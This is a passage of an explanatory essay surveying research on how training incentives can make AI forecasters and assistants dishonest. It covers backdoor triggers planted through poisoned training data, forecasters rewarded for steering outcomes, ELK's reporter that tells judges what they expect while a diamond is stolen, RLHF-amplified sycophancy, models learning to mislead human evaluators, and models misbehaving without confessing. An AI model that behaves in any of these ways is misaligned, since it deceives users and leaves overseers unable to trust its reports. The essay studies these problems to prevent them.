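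Planted content can reach a language model through its training data or through web search. Slocum and colleagues showed, using false documents about baking temperatures, that a few thousand consistent documents can be enough to change what a model says. Planting a hidden trigger can take fewer documents. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes added about 250 documents to the training data of models of several sizes, and the models then produced gibberish whenever they saw a chosen phrase. But the rest of the training data contained nothing about that phrase, whereas a false claim about a well-known event would have to outweigh accurate reports.

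The evidence on web search is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites about a third of the time. Academic researchers tested four chatbots later that year and found such claims in only about one answer in twenty. They concluded that chatbots drew on the network mainly when better sources had little on the subject. NewsGuard's rate may be higher partly because it wrote some of its questions to draw out the falsehoods. Both tests used chatbots that are now out of date.

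A manipulated price can become evidence when journalists quote it. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) matched 918 news sentences to the markets whose odds they quoted. They also found 44,976 occasions on which concentrated, one-sided trading had moved a price by at least five percentage points. In the days after such a move, journalists cited the market about 33 per cent more often than usual. However, an important event may have caused both the trading and the coverage, and the data don't show that any particular move was manipulation.

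Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated how much trading accompanies a five-point move and divided it by the chance that a news story then cites the market. The result was between 0.7 and 1.0 million dollars for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely quote the markets that are cheap to move. The calculation assumes that coverage would follow a deliberate push as often as it follows an ordinary move, so the result isn't the price of buying a news story. Still, a model that searches the news for a forecast could read the quoted odds without learning who had moved them.

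### Moving the outcome

Scoring a model on outcomes protects it from false prices, but some traders can change the outcome. Polymarket runs a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that after the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on the largest Bitcoin exchange jumped by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each window. Prices then partly reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests that the trades did not reflect new information about Bitcoin.

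They classed the 10 per cent of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When late trading in those windows went against a side the market gave a 90 to 100 per cent chance, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal windows. This comparison is weaker evidence than the reversals because a large burst of selling would overturn some results whatever the sellers' motive.

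The best evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which was soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues had identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change. In an equal period afterwards, they made $8,000. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked the accounts for being profitable, but late pushes also no longer overturned results unusually often.

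A forecaster trained on this contract's results before August would have learned real facts about the closing price. She would also have learned to predict what the manipulators would do, just as she would have if her target had been a manipulated average.

### When the forecast changes the event

The Bitcoin traders had to spend money to make their bets come true, but a forecaster whom people believe can sometimes make a forecast come true just by publishing it. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called performative.

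Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Some depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, so the run then happens with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. Here the only self-consistent forecast is 1/3. The expected Brier penalty for any forecast is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p².

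| Forecast | Probability of a run after the forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.400 |

The best forecast is therefore zero, although the bank then suffers a run a fifth of the time. The inaccuracy adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the forecaster's penalty. But runs are now rarer and therefore easier to predict, so the part of the penalty that even a perfectly informed forecaster could not avoid falls by more, from 0.222 to 0.160. The Brier score is strictly proper, but that guarantee depends on the report not changing the event's probability.

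Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast affects the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule can give the best score to a forecast that isn't self-consistent, meaning that it doesn't match what the forecaster believes after announcing it. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

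They also calculate how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope, or how much the event's probability changes for each unit of change in the forecast. If the slope is never larger than L in either direction, the forecast's error is at most L × |p − 1/2|, and so never more than L/2. If L is less than 1, the forecast is also within L/(1 − L) × |p − 1/2| of the self-consistent one. The bank example reaches both limits exactly: with L = 0.4 and a forecast of zero, the error is 0.2 and the distance from the self-consistent forecast is 1/3. A forecaster with a slope of 0.1 could be off by at most five percentage points.

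The same equation covers forecasts that make the predicted event less likely. Suppose warnings about a dam lead to repairs, so a forecast of p gives the dam a 0.9 − 0.4p probability of failing. The self-consistent forecast is 64 per cent, but the best-scoring one is 61 per cent, which leads the dam to fail 66 per cent of the time. The forecaster scores better by understating the danger, because fewer repairs make the failure more certain.

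For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes. These rules must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast badly where the reward is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which grows with the forecaster's influence. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

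### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Requiring forecasts to be self-consistent would not remove the incentive to influence events, because more than one forecast may be self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a bank where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all prove right if announced. The expected Brier penalty for a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60 per cent and 0.09 at 10 or 90. A forecaster would therefore score better by announcing 10 or 90 per cent than 60, and would score equally well whether the bank was then likely to survive or likely to collapse.

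If the forecaster can also choose forecasts that aren't self-consistent, the result is worse. By the same formula, a forecast of 100 per cent gets the best score. A run then happens with probability 0.946, so the expected penalty is only 0.054.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are also hard to catch because, as King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a prediction that makes itself true produces no error for anyone to notice. They give the example of software that predicts where crime will be high. The police send extra patrols there and record more crime, which confirms the prediction even if the area had no more crime than elsewhere. The forecast changes its target, recorded crime, without necessarily changing how much crime occurs.

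### What kind of training rewards influence?

A model trained on a fixed dataset gets no reward for influencing outcomes, because its answers can't change what is already on record. For example, Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model on resolved questions, so it could increase its reward only by predicting the answers better. The records may still reflect the influence of earlier forecasts, as crime records do, but the model being trained isn't rewarded for that influence.

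If people act on a forecast before the event is settled, training on live outcomes can reward a model for influencing the outcome, depending on how the training uses the result. One method treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. In the first bank example, the model starts with a forecast of zero, but runs happen 20 per cent of the time, so the forecast moves to 0.2. Runs then become more common, so it moves to 0.28, then 0.312, and eventually settles at 1/3. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

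The other method, typical of reinforcement learning, publishes different forecasts and strengthens whichever kind scores best. Forecasts near zero receive an average penalty of about 0.200 and forecasts near 1/3 receive about 0.222, so the model learns to forecast zero and thereby to influence depositors, whether or not it represents them.

The method that treats outcomes as given is safer, but it doesn't ensure a good result. At the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, a model that starts below 60 per cent ends up at 10 per cent, while one that starts above 60 ends up at 90. The starting point therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the method isn't designed to influence the bank.

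A model might also try to influence outcomes without having been rewarded for it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one it expects to score best. Developers or customers might keep the models with the best records, which would favour models whose forecasts made events more predictable. A model trained on historical data might also have learned to pursue a good score by any means, which would make no difference until someone used it where its forecasts could affect the outcome. Hudson does not estimate how likely these possibilities are.

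### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy applies when a forecast affects the world through a decision maker who uses it. The decision maker asks for a forecast of what would happen under each plan, then picks a plan. This separates the forecasts from the reaction to them but creates another opportunity for manipulation.

Suppose plan A has a 50 per cent chance of success and plan B has 25 per cent. If a single forecaster reports both honestly, the decision maker picks plan A, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she says plan A has only a 20 per cent chance, the decision maker picks plan B, and her expected penalty falls to 0.19. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries plan A. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one forecaster and a decision maker who always takes the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike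 can prevent this.

Hudson uses two or more forecasters and scores each one on her own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, which makes the scores zero-sum. If two honest forecasters face the choice above, they tie under either plan, so neither gains from steering the decision maker to the more predictable plan.

Two forecasters who told the same lie would also tie, so the remedy needs a decision rule that lets one of them gain by switching to the truth. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker judges each plan by the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose plan A's true chance is 50 per cent, but both forecasters say 20 per cent. If one switches to 50 per cent, the decision maker picks plan A, and the honest forecaster beats her rival by an expected 0.09. Suppose instead that plan B's true chance is 25 per cent, but both say 60 per cent. If one switches to 25 per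 cent, the decision maker still picks plan B because of the other's forecast, and the honest forecaster wins by an expected 0.12.

By the theorem, honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision maker picks the best plan and all the forecasts for that plan are honest. Forecasts for rejected plans may be dishonest, but the decision maker can give forecasters a reason to be honest about all the acceptable plans by sometimes choosing among them at random. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores can achieve the main result if the rules treat all plans, outcomes and forecasters alike. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

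Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing a simulated decision maker. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When the networks competed for zero-sum scores, both their accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

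In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between identical copies reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the reward for influence, which works like training on historical data. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network reduced it faster and further, perhaps because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. So competition may add only a modest benefit when developers control the training and can remove the reward for influence. Competition would matter more for a model that already chooses its forecasts to maximise its score, but these experiments are too simple to show whether it would work on such a model.

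The remedy also leaves forecasters some influence over the outcome if the plans are too vague. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit without saying what he would order. A forecaster who predicts that he won't enjoy the meal might lead him to order something cheap. More detailed plans reduce the problem, and Hudson shows how to search a long list of them with few comparisons.

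A more serious limit is the assumption that all forecasters know the same things. Suppose one of two forecasters knows nothing and always says 50 per cent, which gives her a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. The decision maker averages the two forecasts. Hudson proves that this rule also works when the two forecasters are equally informed and the decision maker's preferences meet a standard condition. If the informed forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks plan A and the two forecasters tie. If the informed forecaster instead says that plan A has a 20 per cent chance, its average falls to 35 per cent, below plan B's 37.5 per cent. The decision maker then picks plan B, and the informed forecaster wins by 0.06.

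Using two copies of the same model makes equal knowledge more plausible. But the copies will also share most of their mistakes, and neither can gain by correcting a mistake that both fail to detect.

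## Can training for honesty produce a model that says what its judges believe?

A forecast about a bank can eventually be checked against what happens. Many other questions people ask an AI system, such as whether a contract has a flaw or a plan is safe, have no outcome that arrives in time to train on. For these questions, developers reward answers that a judge, either a person or another model, approves of. A model can get that approval by being right or by predicting what the judge will believe.

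### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard illustration of this problem. In it, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, traps and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video still looks perfect.

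To predict that video, the system must in some sense have computed that the camera would be filming a picture, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still in the room. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label, and hope that it will still answer correctly in cases they can't follow.

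Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers with what the predictor represents as true, so it would say that the diamond is gone. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video, so it would say that the diamond is safe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly.

Asking a model whether it says what is true or what its judges believe doesn't settle the question. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe, and that therefore says yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

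### When the judges make mistakes

So far the judges have made no mistakes. Suppose instead that they mislabel 5 per cent of the answers. The table shows how often each kind of reporter would agree with their labels.

| Reporter | Judges' mistakes are predictable | Judges' mistakes are random |
|---|---|---|
| Always says what is true | 95% | 95% |
| Says what the judges would conclude | 100% | 95% |
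| Says what is true, except where it recognises the judges' commonest mistake (3 of the 5 points) | 98% | 95% |

Random mistakes lower every reporter's score equally because no reporter can predict them, but predictable mistakes favour the human simulator. It needs to match more than 95 per cent of the labels to outscore a truthful reporter. Real training seems most likely to produce the reporter in the last row, which is truthful most of the time but has learned to repeat a few of the judges' predictable mistakes.

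Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic error favours the simulator, and they suggest ways to limit the damage. Judges could penalise only those answers they are confident are worse than some alternative, and skip cases they are unsure about. Another AI could point out how a judge might be wrong. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour and recheck or discard them. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably do no harm, but a rate of 5 per cent would mean 500 wrong labels.

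### Which reporter would training find?

With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well, so the result depends on which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game in which one player proposes a training method that should favour the direct translator, and the other looks for any conceivable case in which that method would produce the human simulator instead.

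The direct translator is simpler than the simulator when the predictor is not very sophisticated, because it needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. As the predictor gets more sophisticated, the dictionary gets longer but the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, for example, the rule that turns atoms into "the diamond is in the room" could be very long. The simulator could therefore be simpler if the predictor is sophisticated enough.

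Rewarding quick answers also seems to favour translation, because the predictor has already worked out what happened and the translator only has to look it up. But a person's conclusion may be settled before the facts are. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first rigs the camera and will then take the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is not yet settled. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop at that point and report that the diamond is safe.

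A subtler test compares the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose the vault's software sometimes shows an odd pattern that people can see but think harmless. When the pattern appears, the true chance of camera tampering is 49 per cent and, independently, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief. People would put both chances at 1 per cent. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. Each time it does, a human simulator answers as people would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations. Across all the cases with the pattern, it therefore gives tampering a 25 per cent chance, a safe diamond a 25 per cent chance, and both together almost no chance. Independent events with those chances would coincide about 6 per cent of the time.

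The direct translator gives 49 per cent and 1 per cent without the negative correlation, which would therefore expose the simulator. However, a reporter trained to pass this test could learn to adjust its answers until the correlations looked right. Christiano and colleagues think this might take more computation than answering truthfully, but they regard the question as open.

These arguments assume that the reporter learns from scratch, but a language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe by predicting what they write. Simulating a judge may therefore require little further learning. Christiano and colleagues warn that letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor might favour imitation of humans. A language model may also represent the truth, but Ravfogel and colleagues showed in experiments that what looks like a representation of truth can instead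 represent the most frequent claim in the training text.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better training methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to each of the main types of proposal.

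The largest group of prize-winners wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, since true answers should be more useful than a person's guesses. ARC replied that a reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. A thief might put up a false picture in one second, then in half a second, and so on until it goes up between two frames of the video. The facts barely change from one attempt to the next, but a human simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" barely changes what is stored but greatly changes the facts it describes. Choosing reporters that agree with one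 another does not help either, because human simulators would also agree with one another.

ARC rejects a method if it fails in any conceivable case, so its counterexamples do not show how often real training would produce a human simulator. When the 2021 report came out, Christiano put the chance that any method could meet this standard at about 50 per cent. For a developer who needed a method immediately, the report recommends training many different reporters and treating the diamond as stolen if any of them reports a theft, since a reporter that contradicts what people would have believed is probably not simulating them.

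### Approval and agreement

Sycophancy is the easiest case to test, because the judge states a belief and the experimenter can see whether the model adopts it. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. To look for a cause, the researchers examined data on which answers people prefer, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. But when the researchers used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select answers more strongly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

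Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when approval training will increase agreement with false beliefs. Training usually maximises an answer's predicted approval, called its reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

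Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. If every agreeing answer earns δ more than every correction, then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βδ).

The reward comes from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual model of such choices, δ is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the agreeing answer. If people prefer it 60 per cent of the time, those odds are 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β. The table gives the results for two models, one that originally agreed with the false belief 30 per cent of the time and one that originally agreed 1 per cent.

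| Strength of training, β | Agreed 30% of the time | Agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

A fairly small preference among judges can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the original model rarely agrees with the error, but the last row shows that strong enough training weakens that protection too. The same formula applies when most judges prefer the correction. If 60 per cent do, training at strength 5 reduces the first model's rate of agreement from 30 to 5 per cent.

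When rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, strong training favours the answers with the very highest rewards, so a few exceptionally persuasive agreeing answers can outweigh corrections that judges like better on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this predicted which way the models drifted. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the original model's level. But they define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief, so someone still has to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

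OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become flattering and too eager to agree. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the other rewards that limited sycophancy. In trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

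Users may like sycophancy even when it harms them. In *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that people who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair a quarrel, but rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Users who judge this way will reward agreement however carefully the developer collects their ratings.

### Sycophancy without approval training

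Sycophancy has sources other than approval training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that larger language models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. The models in that study agreed with users before any approval training, and the training neither increased nor removed this tendency.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find out at which stage of training sycophancy begins. Some had learned only to predict text. Others had also learned to imitate example conversations, and some of those had then learned from preferences between answers. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that a particular option was right.

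A count of changed answers depends both on how much the claim influences a model and on how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the model's lead, the logarithm of how many times more probable its own answer is than the suggested one. If the model gives its own answer 80 per cent and the suggested one 5 per cent, the lead is log(16), or about 2.8. The claim's push is how much it reduces that lead. A push of 2 would leave this model's answer unchanged but overturn an answer with a lead of 1.

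Every text-only model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training made the models much more confident, multiplying the lead of their preferred answers by about 2 to 20, so they changed their answers less often even when a claim pushed them just as hard. Deferring to the professor can be reasonable, because a professor's opinion is evidence. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

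The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and no alternative answer. The text-only models kept most of their answers, and almost all of them on the 20 per cent of questions where they were most certain. The released versions gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most certain ones.

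When the user named a wrong answer instead, the further-trained models adopted it 61 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same claim came before the question. Several abandoned their most confident answers nearly as readily as their least confident ones. One released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, mostly kept its confident answers, so this kind of training does not always make a model give in.

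Models began giving in to users' objections before any training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate example conversations gave in most often, and preference training then reduced this. In the OLMo 2 family, models gave in more often after each stage. Shapira's formula is consistent with both results, since whether preference training increases or reduces giving in depends on which answers the judges preferred. Perhaps the assistants in the example conversations usually concede when a user objects, but Yao and colleagues did not test which part of the training is responsible. Other studies from 2026 locate the change at different stages.

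Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of each answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason before they reply. Training models to sound warmer can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026.

When a model drops a correct answer after being asked "Are you sure?", it is responding to a cue, and the user can often see this happen. A human simulator would be harder to catch because it would have to predict the judge's conclusion before the judge had reached or stated it.

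### More convincing but no more correct

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models for approval on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. On the passages, the models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs.

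The reward in this experiment depended only on whether an answer would win approval, so a model could score higher by learning the judge's weaknesses. The models need not have represented those weaknesses, since training strengthens any behavior that wins approval, whatever the reason. The judges were also short of time, and the models were small even for 2024. With more time, the judges would presumably have caught more errors, but a more capable model might have made errors that take longer to find.

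### Training and testing for honesty

Honesty benchmarks are designed to avoid relying on a judge's view of the facts. For example, the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues detects when a model changes its answer under pressure. But a human simulator would do well on it by always giving the popular answer, even under pressure, because MASK counts the answer given without pressure as the model's belief.

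OpenAI tried rewarding honesty directly in late 2025 by training a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after each answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. A second model grades the confession for honesty alone, and the grade has no effect on the reward for the original answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must have been higher.

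The reward depends on whether the confession satisfies the grader. A model that could predict exactly what the grader would notice could confess only to that. OpenAI argues that admitting the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will pass the check. This is the same hope as in the diamond example, where telling the truth might take less computation than simulating a person. The argument is most plausible when the grader can see what the model did, and weaker for a fact that appears nowhere in the record, such as a flaw that the model noticed and never mentioned.

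In November 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested honesty methods on models that they had trained or instructed to lie about questions the models could answer correctly. Because the researchers had created the dishonesty themselves, they had the correct answers available. Simple methods worked best, namely further training on general examples of honest behaviour and prompting the models to be honest. Together these raised the share of honest answers from roughly a quarter to more than half, though the models still often lied.

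Predicting the judge's beliefs would not be enough to pass these tests, because the researchers scored the answers against facts that they had planted or could verify. The tests therefore measure whether a method can undo a known lie, not whether it would reveal something only the model knows, as in the vault. Christiano and colleagues would expect success on the first problem to be weak evidence of success on the second, since a human simulator also answers correctly whenever people know the answer.

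### Better-informed judges

If training teaches a model to say what its judges believe, developers can try to give the judges better beliefs. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote passages, which a program checked for accuracy. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. The questions came from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used when they found that one-sided answers had become more misleading. Having an opponent seems to help, though some of the improvement must have come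 from the verified quotations, which let the judges see evidence directly.

Another proposal rewards predictions of what a person will conclude after hearing the arguments. In the version that Evan Hubinger called market making in 2020, one model predicts the probability a person will finally assign to a claim. A second model supplies arguments and earns a reward for every change it causes in that prediction. Once it finds no argument that would change the prediction further, the person states a probability, and training scores the first model against it. The training target is explicitly a belief, but Hubinger hoped that a belief no further argument would change would be close to the truth.

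The way such a scheme rewards information matters, as a forecasting example in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows. A reader gives an event a probability of 10 per cent. A persuasive claim would raise this to 40 per cent, but added context would lower it to 20. Suppose the reader pays an informant according to how much she expects the information to improve her logarithmic score, judging by what she knows once she has read it. The claim alone then earns 0.31, while the claim with its context earns only 0.04. An informant who knows both earns more by leaving out the context.

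Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let further AI informants respond, and calculate all the rewards at the end, using the reader's final belief. If a second informant adds the context, the reader ends at 20 per cent. Measured against that belief, the first informant's claim moved her too far, so the first informant loses 0.05 and the second earns 0.09 for the correction. The first informant would have earned 0.04 by giving both facts at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first informant gives information that nobody else can profitably extend, and the others stay silent.

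Even so, the final belief can be wrong. In their own counterexample, a true argument supports the better of two choices, an easy reply appears to refute it, and rebutting that reply takes more effort than it is worth. The first informant expects this and never makes the argument, so the person keeps the worse choice. The scheme ends with the belief that survives every argument worth the effort of making, which depends on how hard things are to explain as well as on the facts.

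The Alignment Research Center raised a broader objection to contest entries that relied on a sequence of improving judges. The objection would apply even if debate worked as intended. Suppose developers train a reporter on labels from better and better judges, each with more time and more AI help than the last. They hope it will learn to tell the truth, but it could instead learn to simulate a judge somewhat better than any who supplied the labels. Such a reporter would make no mistakes in training, but it would still miss any tampering that the simulated judge would miss.

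A gap could remain if people cannot learn everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people could do so with a reasonable amount of computation. They compare a system that predicts how a protein will fold with one that can also explain why, and suggest that the second could take much more computation to train. If so, a predictor might find a way to corrupt the camera through some property of its transistors that no practical debate would uncover.

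Better judges still help, because the fewer predictable mistakes they make, the smaller the simulator's advantage in training. In the earlier table, cutting those mistakes from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the truthful reporter's agreement with the labels from 95 to 99 per cent, while the simulator's would stay at 100 per cent.

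## Can agreement among respondents be used to reward honest answers?

A developer who has no reliable judge can ask several respondents, human or machine, the same question and reward each answer for how well it helps predict the others. This method, called peer prediction, needs no answer key.

Paying people simply for agreeing would not keep them honest. Suppose nine in ten restaurants in a town are good, and one meal gives the right impression 80 per cent of the time. A diner who has a bad meal should still think the restaurant is 69 per cent likely to be good, and the next diner 62 per cent likely to call it good. If she earns a reward for matching the next diner's answer, she should say "good" despite her bad meal because, as in Keynes's contest, her own experience is only a clue to what others will say.

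### Scoring the forecast behind an answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed scoring the forecast implied by a diner's report. The diner says only "good" or "bad". The system calculates the probability that someone with the reported experience should give to the next diner saying "good", then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In this example, the probability is 78 per cent after a good meal and 62 per cent after a bad one. The diner who had the bad meal believes the 62 per cent figure, so she expects a lower Brier penalty for telling the truth (0.237) than for lying (0.265).

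This works only if the system has the correct figures for how common good restaurants are and how reliable one meal is, the diners believe the same figures, and the next diner is honest. If every diner says "good" regardless of the meal, the system always forecasts "good" at 78 per cent and the next report is always "good". Each diner's penalty is then 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when everyone is honest. A lone diner who reports a bad meal gets a penalty of 0.148, so no diner has an incentive to be the first to report honestly. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "good", which carries a lower penalty.

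### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec removed the need for the system to know the statistics. In his Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Predictions earn points for accuracy. An answer earns

log(actual share of respondents who gave it / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

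The table shows the actual and predicted shares for a large crowd of honest diners.

| Answer | If the restaurant is good | If the restaurant is bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 80% (predicted 75%) | 20% (predicted 65%) |
| "Bad" | 20% (predicted 24%) | 80% (predicted 34%) |

The diner who had a bad meal still thinks the restaurant is probably good. But saying "bad" would lower her score only a little if the restaurant is good, and would raise it a lot if the restaurant is bad. With natural logarithms, her expected score is 0.13 for "bad" and −0.31 for "good". The honest answer has the higher expected score because her own experience leads her to expect more bad meals than the rest of the crowd does.

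The guarantee behind Prelec's Bayesian truth serum requires respondents to share the same background beliefs and expect one another to be honest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that it also requires infinitely many respondents, although later versions work with as few as three. The serum can be used for questions that only the respondent can answer. In 2012, Leslie John and colleagues surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices, and more of them admitted to such practices when a charity donation depended on their truth serum scores.

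### The surprisingly popular rule

The same pair of questions can also help find the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and those who said no expected to be in the minority, so the average predicted vote for "yes" was higher than the actual vote. The surprisingly popular rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted, which here was "no".

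To see why this should work, imagine two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. More people would say yes in the first world. Respondents know roughly how the vote would split in each world but not which world they live in, so each one's prediction is an average:

predicted "yes" share = c × (share if "yes" is correct) + (1 − c) × (share if "no" is correct),

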